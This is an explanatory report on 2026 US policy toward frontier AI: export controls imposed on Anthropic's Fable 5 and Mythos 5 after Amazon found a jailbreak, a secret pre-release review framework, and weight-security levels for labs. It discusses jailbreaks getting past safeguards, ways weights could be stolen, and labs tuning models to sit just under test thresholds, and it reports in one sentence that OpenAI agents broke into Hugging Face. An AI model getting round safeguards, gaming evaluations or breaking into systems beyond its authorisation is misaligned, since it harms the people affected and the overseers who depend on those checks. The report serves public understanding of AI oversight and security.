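Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, according to Fortune (2026).

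The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, a Friday. He required a licence for sending either model abroad, for moving it between foreign countries, and for releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The requirement took effect at once and would last until the department changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter was confidential, but Bloomberg published it on June 16.

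| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Vetted partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | No customers | Listed organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from July 1 | Listed organisations, with wider access under discussion |

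### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Business customers made compliance harder. Many people use Claude through another company's software, some of which sends requests automatically. To comply while keeping the models available, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and sometimes of its customers' customers. Because the order took effect immediately, shutting the models down was the only safe way to obey it. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

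### What officials feared

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models or obtaining them through someone else. He did not explain what made the risk unacceptable, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that unauthorised Chinese access was another worry.

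David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. The administration then acted "reluctantly", Sacks said, and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

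An unnamed official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A restriction based on the flaw would end once the flaw was repaired, but this reason concerns the model's ability and would apply to any equally capable model. It is much closer to a general case for keeping strong models from the public.

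The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported the order in *Under the Radar*. It argued that the country could not compromise on Americans' safety "so that companies can improve their bottom line", or let adversaries have hacking abilities that might soon be the world's best. The institute wanted the government to go further and learn about models that labs had not yet announced.

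### Anthropic's reply and the security experts

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software weaknesses, all already known. It said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

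In Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the weaknesses described in Amazon's report. For one weakness, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit it, and all eight other models Anthropic listed could do that too. If these results are right, China's military intelligence already had a Chinese model that could do everything in the report.

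Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outside experts made the same point before it published them. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the software company Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later.

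Stamos said that officials were alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a short demonstration that a weakness is real. Attackers can build on one, but defenders use it to understand what they have to repair. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She saw no fix that would keep the model as useful to defenders.

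The experts' case is strong on the flaw in Fable 5 but weaker on Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Stamos himself said that the Mythos models, unlike Fable 5, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. An official who worried about foreign spies getting Mythos 5 through one of Anthropic's partners had a reason to act that didn't depend on Amazon's finding. In a similar earlier case, Anthropic withdrew a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls, a source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026).

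The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first response to Amazon's report was that "this is not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Both sources were anonymous and had reason to favor their own side.

Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge, since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Singling out Anthropic's models is hard to explain if officials were worried about what the models could do. It makes more sense if they thought Anthropic in particular had ignored a warning,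 or if they wanted to punish the company.

Anthropic complained that Commerce had acted without a process set out in law, but it did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The open letter likewise asked for democratic rule-making and for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem, according to Defense One (2026).

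### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order may also have gone beyond what export law allows. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, but he restricted people from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that there is a more basic problem, because the deemed-export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, and Fable 5's customers never see its weights.

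The government could reply that distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to releasing it. The essay's counterargument is an analogy with ordinary software. With great effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more open to the government's position and called its legal framework "facially plausible". The weights are clearly technology, and some of the models' answers might be too, if they help someone build hacking tools that export law already controls. But he doubted that this would justify cutting off all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology,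 because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

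Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was no longer a restriction for a judge to suspend. It therefore remains unsettled whether using a model is an export.

### How Anthropic got the models back

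Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic had to identify only the organisation, not each person in it. It also gave officials control of the customer list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

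For four days, the government let selected organisations use the more dangerous version while keeping the safer one from the public. This makes sense if the aim is to help defenders while keeping attackers out, but it also meant that only companies the government approved of could use Anthropic's best model.

By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

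That day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models, according to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests.

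Even after the legal controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. It also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

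### The order as a precedent

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, that answer is awkward for the government, because its own testers thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Commerce acted.

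Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that such letters don't require it. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models. In the meantime, he said, labs knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary review that Trump had set up on June 2. A lab deciding whether to refuse an official's request must now consider that a letter could shut down its newest product the same evening.

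The restriction was modest. The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, so the loss lasted roughly 15% of that gap. The reasons officials gave concerned hacking and did not mention automated research. Lutnick named only two models, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept using a newer, unannounced one. According to the America First Policy Institute, some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing any controls.

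The government had commercial reasons to keep the episode short. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and an official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Foreign governments had already noticed how exposed they were to a cut-off. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that this one strengthened Europe's push for home-grown models. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, cautioned in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the cut-off as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether or not the security concern was sound.

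No similar order against another lab is publicly known. A second order might affect Americans less than the first, when they lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check AI users' nationality. A lab that could do this reliably could obey the same order and keep selling to Americans.

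## Government review before release

The order against Fable 5 came after the model went on sale. During the same months, officials were setting up ways to examine models before release. By late June they were also approving the first customers, which gave the government a role in staged release, a practice that had begun as a company's own precaution.

### From Mythos Preview to the testing agreements

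Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners in April 2026, though no law required it to. Amodei also took his concerns about the model to Washington, and David Sacks later blamed him for the government's reaction. On a podcast quoted by Gorge News Center, Sacks complained that Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

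By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model, according to a New York Times report described in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted a weaker system, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them. The order Trump signed is close to the weaker version.

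On May 5 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, dating from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Every major American frontier lab was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and had already completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had tried to beat China through rapid innovation without guardrails.

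The agreements made less difference to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI was also a weak institution to rely on. It has no permanent basis in law. In April it lost its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his past work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, noted in a letter to Lutnick.

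### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Under its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a review works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
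3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.
5. The developer chooses when to release the model to the public, since the order sets no rule for this step.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order doesn't cover a model that could automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon unless that model is also good at hacking. The order therefore doesn't directly address the danger that most worries Aschenbrenner, although a model good enough at programming to do AI research would probably be a capable hacker too.

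Under the order, the government would get models 30 days before their release to trusted partners. Many news reports mistakenly said 30 days before public release. The public could wait much longer than that, because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable 5 went on sale. A full government review before the partner stage would have made the total wait about three months, which is three-quarters of the average lag between closed and open-weight models.

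The order's 30 days are a maximum. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on May 20 that an earlier draft called for labs to share models at least 90 days before public release.

Labs take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in its section on model review authorises mandatory licensing or permits. But another section leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so labs have less protection than the clause suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

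The order promises "appropriate" protection for a lab's confidential information and intellectual property, but it creates no rights enforceable in court. If details of a model leaked from a review, the lab would need a separate agreement or another law to sue.

The review may be close to mandatory in practice because a lab that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The Congressional Research Service worries that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review period was too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of several labs' models in federal systems would create a new target for attackers.

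The agencies may also lack the staff for the job, and the order provides no new money. It makes three of them jointly responsible for the benchmark: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

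Other parts of the order would make the models more widely available. CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and distributes fixes. The officials who classify the test of a model's hacking ability are therefore also supposed to help defenders get that model.

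### The GPT-5.6 restriction

Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, but OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready in June. A source told Gold that the White House had asked the company to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

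On June 25 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 Sol "customer by customer", The Information reported. The next day OpenAI announced the model and limited access to roughly 20 approved customers, without naming them.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". It added that Sol did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix weaknesses than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

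No law forced OpenAI to agree, but Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick on June 24, twelve days after a letter from Lutnick shut down Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI was also exploring going public, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight with the government. These circumstances make it hard to know how freely the company agreed.

The request had much less legal force than the export order, but for a few days the two had similar effects, with the government approving the customers for the strongest new models at two competing labs. On June 26, the day OpenAI announced its restricted release, Lutnick sent Anthropic the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again.

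Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" without any law, process or oversight. She had a good case, because the framework for choosing trusted partners did not yet exist. Companies were also unsure which part of the government was in charge. The White House had made the request to OpenAI, and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

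OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, so most customers waited only 13 days. That month CNBC reported that officials were choosing who got access to new models, and the White House denied it. The denial could be narrowly accurate if labs proposed the customers and officials only approved them. But both Altman's memo and OpenAI's announcement described government approval, and a company that officials rejected would have had to wait whether or not a lab had proposed it.

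### The framework nobody may read

The administration finished the framework on time. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The administration has also kept the framework from the public, although it is not classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The June order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, although CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* said it required the administration to withhold the framework. The order neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out.

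White House staff presented the framework on August 4 to a small group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely largely on memory. It also reported that they had earlier seen a draft and sent back changes. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the day of the meeting, said the companies had yet to see any details. Both accounts can be right if Semafor's sources meant the final version.

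Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. The fullest accounts are Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework finished? | Yes | White House official |
| Must labs take part? | No | Text of the June order |
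| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Leaks |
| What do those terms mean? | The framework has no clear definitions | Leaks |
| Does it cover open-weight models? | No, and it states that it does not restrict them after release | Leaks |
| When should a lab submit a model? | As close to public release as possible | Leaks |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the government | Leaks |
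| Which partners, or allied governments, get early access? | Unclear | None |

The vague definition leaves officials a lot of discretion. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". Because the NSA's threshold is also secret, a lab can't work out in advance whether its next model will be covered and has to ask.

The review excludes open-weight models because it is voluntary and needs a developer who wants to cooperate with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. But a strong open-weight model can help hackers as much as a closed one, and users can download it before any official has seen it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier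 AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will become harder to defend as open models approach closed ones in hacking ability.

Smaller American labs that publish their model weights avoid a 30-day review, and avoiding it could help them catch up with the leading labs. However, some of these smaller labs told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model for review.

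According to the leaks, models under review would also be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff. That would be an unusual restriction on a lab's use of its internal model, but the word might only refer to people handling the copy under review. Even if Nolan is right, a lab could already have used the model in its own research for months before the restriction began, because labs are supposed to submit models that are almost ready for sale.

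### Whether the tests should be secret

Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation have all objected to the secrecy over the tests and the framework. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wants more public oversight. Its senior fellow Aya Ibrahim said people cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good, and would not know if companies or governments were using models with harmful abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, argued that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only the technology companies know what is in it.

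Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That overstates the framework as written, because no lab needs approval under it. It better describes the GPT-5.6 release, where customers needed the government's approval.

Trahan objects to the agencies in charge, arguing that national security agencies are harder to question than a civilian-led body. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put such a body in charge of frontier AI.

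A columnist for Semafor partly defends the secrecy. He thinks the review is useful mainly because it lets the government learn before others what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, and any government would want to keep that knowledge private. He agrees that a secret process does not inspire confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. But he suspects that officials have little to hide so far, because no one knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

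His argument works well for the test questions. A lab that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might learn which software weaknesses the government knows about. Whether to keep the threshold secret is less clear. Publishing it would let labs plan their releases, but would also let them adjust a model to score just below it.

Hiding the review procedure is much harder to justify than hiding the test questions. A lab could know who reviews its model, how officials choose partners and how to contest a decision without seeing any test questions. The government did not classify the framework, which suggests it doesn't think publication would damage national security.

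If officials publish a finding that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system, they warn the owners of those systems but also show attackers which model to use. Software researchers often handle a similar problem by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after the maker has had time to fix it. Officials could delay their reports in the same way, though waiting helps less when the danger comes from the model's general ability, which a lab can't fix like a bug.

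In a June 26 letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on it. He also welcomed the NSA's expertise and acknowledged the risk that rivals might steal American technology.

CAISI has continued to publish some findings. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. According to Khanna's letter, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during the tests. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

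The CAISI evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite all concern Chinese models. Such reports can steer customers away from American companies' rivals, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal its maker's secrets or hurt its sales. Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently before a release, but a weaker one once the American model is on sale. The danger of helping attackers explains the difference less well, because anyone can download Kimi K3, and hackers could learn from its published assessment about a capable model they could use immediately.

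### Later models

As of September 10, the White House had not published the framework and did not have to release the results of its reviews, according to CBS News (2026). Altman said OpenAI had submitted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to the government. The review did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra in September, even though it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Officials may still have influenced Astra's safeguards or the choice of early users.

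The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models, and Nolan reports that a secret, unreleased model was partly responsible. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent.

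Even less is known about Google's Gemini 4. Google signed a testing agreement in May and attended the August briefing, so it was able to submit the model for review and had reasons to do so. But the review is voluntary, and neither Google nor the government has to disclose whether Gemini 4 was reviewed. A customer waiting for access would have no reliable way to tell whether Google was being cautious or officials had asked it to wait.

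## Security requirements inside the labs

The government's review of new models is voluntary and leaves public release to the labs. A rule about guarding model weights could do more than this review to keep the best models from the public, even if it didn't cover sales, because the strictest known protections keep weights on computers with no outside connection, where customers can't reach them.

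### The five security levels

Most people who discuss lab security use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Each level includes everything in the levels below it and adds defences against a stronger attacker. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from labs, government and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one.

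| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can spend on one operation | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
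| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee's access | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading spy agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

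A leading state can run more than 100 SL4-type operations each year, but it reserves the largest for a handful of targets. The security level a lab needs therefore depends on how much a foreign government wants its model. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious priority.

RAND did not decide which models need which level. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed guess at what would stop such an operation.

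RAND did not estimate a price for each level, but it warned that cost and effort rise steeply and that some SL5 measures could take years. It concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who led that study, later proposed a federal programme to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that the research alone could take five years.

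### How far the labs have got

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), whose first version was published in May 2026, sets out a detailed standard for the highest security level. It starts with the requirements that labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and new security teams. A task force of more than 50 participants from labs, chip suppliers, data centre operators and the national security community produced the standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's engineers are building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs and aim to show a workable route by 2028, according to MATS, a research training programme. A rule requiring SL5 in late 2026 would therefore require security that labs are still learning to build.

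Labs don't usually rate themselves on RAND's scale. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That month Anthropic adopted safeguards at roughly SL3, meant to stop theft by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by the most sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically targeted the company. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for only SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

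Anthropic planned to have stronger security by the time it reached its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. It now says it has reached the threshold, but outsiders still can't tell which attackers it could stop.

The government has begun to turn the levels into official guidance. In July 2026 the federal standards agency, NIST (2026), held a workshop with sessions on an SL3 standard from RAND and a set of SL5 controls for data centres. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released a draft for the agency, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft offers recommendations and responds to the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security data centres. Labs may ignore recommendations, but officials who later wanted a mandate could write a finished standard into a contract much faster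 than they could develop one.

### Why isolation conflicts with selling a model

If the government required SL5 for any model that could automate AI research, a lab would train such a model in an isolated data centre, keep very few copies, and let only a small, vetted group handle the weights.

To sell access to the same model, the lab would have to put copies on many servers, probably in several places, and connect them to the internet to accept requests from millions of strangers. Its engineers would need to repair and update the service quickly, at any hour. Each extra copy is another target for a thief, each connection is a possible way in, and each engineer is someone a spy could bribe or threaten.

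RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts models in "production use" from complete isolation, but it adds that more research is needed before a lab can serve customers and still meet SL5. No working design for this existed in 2024. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo explained that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. Cryptographers have tested their systems for decades and know that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. AI developers have no comparable assurance, and researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model using only queries.

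A lab can still adopt many protections while serving the public. Customers don't need access to the weights, so the lab can encrypt them, guard its buildings and require staff to use the model through software that blocks copying. It can also limit how many queries each account sends. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which chips protect the weights even while using them. This would also let a lab keep its customers, but the technology wasn't ready for large-scale commercial use in mid-2024.

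Limits on outgoing data are a harder case. They work because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while its written answers are tiny. If a server can send out 10,000 bytes a second, enough for well over a thousand words, a thief using the whole connection would need more than six years to copy a two-terabyte model. But if the lab ran 1,000 such servers and the thief took a different piece of the model from each, copying it would take a little over two days.

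The thief would also have to displace most of the answers going to customers, which the lab would probably notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data while still selling Claude, so a lab can do both to some degree. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work. The example suggests that the limits protect a model on a few servers much better than one that serves customers worldwide.

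Other SL5 measures fit badly with a commercial service. Complete disconnection rules out serving ordinary customers online. Some experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which would make it hard to staff a worldwide service around the clock. SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping the system running. An engineer couldn't plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault, so customers would face longer outages.

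### A guarded research model and a weaker product

A lab under an SL5 mandate could delay its best model until someone worked out how to serve it securely. It could also offer the model from a few secure sites, probably at a high price. The easiest choice would be to sell a weaker model that the rule didn't cover.

The lab would keep its strongest model in the isolated data centre and use it for research. It would distil a smaller model to sell, and move only that model's weights to its public servers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does much the same with Agent-3-mini. A thief who broke into the public servers would get only the weaker model. The strongest model would also stay unreleased without the government ever ordering the lab to withhold anything.

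Automated research makes this arrangement more attractive. Thousands of copies of a model can write code and run experiments inside an isolated data centre without leaving it or having contact with outsiders. They would lose access to the live internet, which would hinder some work, but a lab could bring in copies of the papers and software they need. Isolation would then hurt the lab's research far less than its sales.

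The lab would still need revenue to pay for its next model. Customers would leave for foreign open-weight models if its public product became too weak. An American competitor would be less of a threat if it had to follow the same rule.

The effect on the public depends heavily on which security level the government requires. An SL3 mandate would allow labs to sell their best models much as they do now. An SL5 mandate for models above a certain capability would keep the public from using those models until labs could serve customers at SL5.

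Nevo wants the government to develop the tools so that labs or agencies can use them if necessary, but he doesn't propose mandating their use. He argues that having this option wouldn't in itself slow AI development or use, which seems right as long as the tools remain optional. His plan would begin with small secure sites that run finished models, including for government clients, so officials might have secure access to a strong model well before the public did.

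Some proposals would protect internal models without restricting products. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that unreleased models are the main target for Chinese spies. It recommends voluntary security guidelines and classified warnings to labs about threats. These measures would help labs learn more about their attackers, but wouldn't solve the technical problem of serving a model at SL5.

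### Compartments and the speed of research

Rules that protect research methods interfere with researchers' work more than rules that protect weights, because researchers carry the methods in their heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to these methods after consulting 20 experts. The paper's main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it.

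At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to colleagues who need it. The third adds written access lists and codewords. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and the lab restricts foreign travel, reviews staff publications and requires staff to report some relationships. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site.

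A spy inside one compartment could steal only what that group knew. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Oppenheimer made the same objection to General Groves at Los Alamos. The experts who wanted strong compartments mostly accepted that these would hinder research. Their critics mostly accepted that states were a serious threat, but the two sides disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost work.

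The progress lost to slower research accumulates. A lab that works at twice the ordinary pace makes 24 months of ordinary progress in a year, so its four-month lead equals eight months of ordinary progress. Security rules that slowed the lab by 10% for a year would set it back 2.4 months of ordinary progress. A 30% slowdown would set it back 7.2 months, almost as much as losing the lead to theft. Aschenbrenner's willingness to accept a 10% slowdown is easy to defend if theft is likely, but compartments that slowed research much more would be justified only if they prevented a theft that was otherwise nearly certain.

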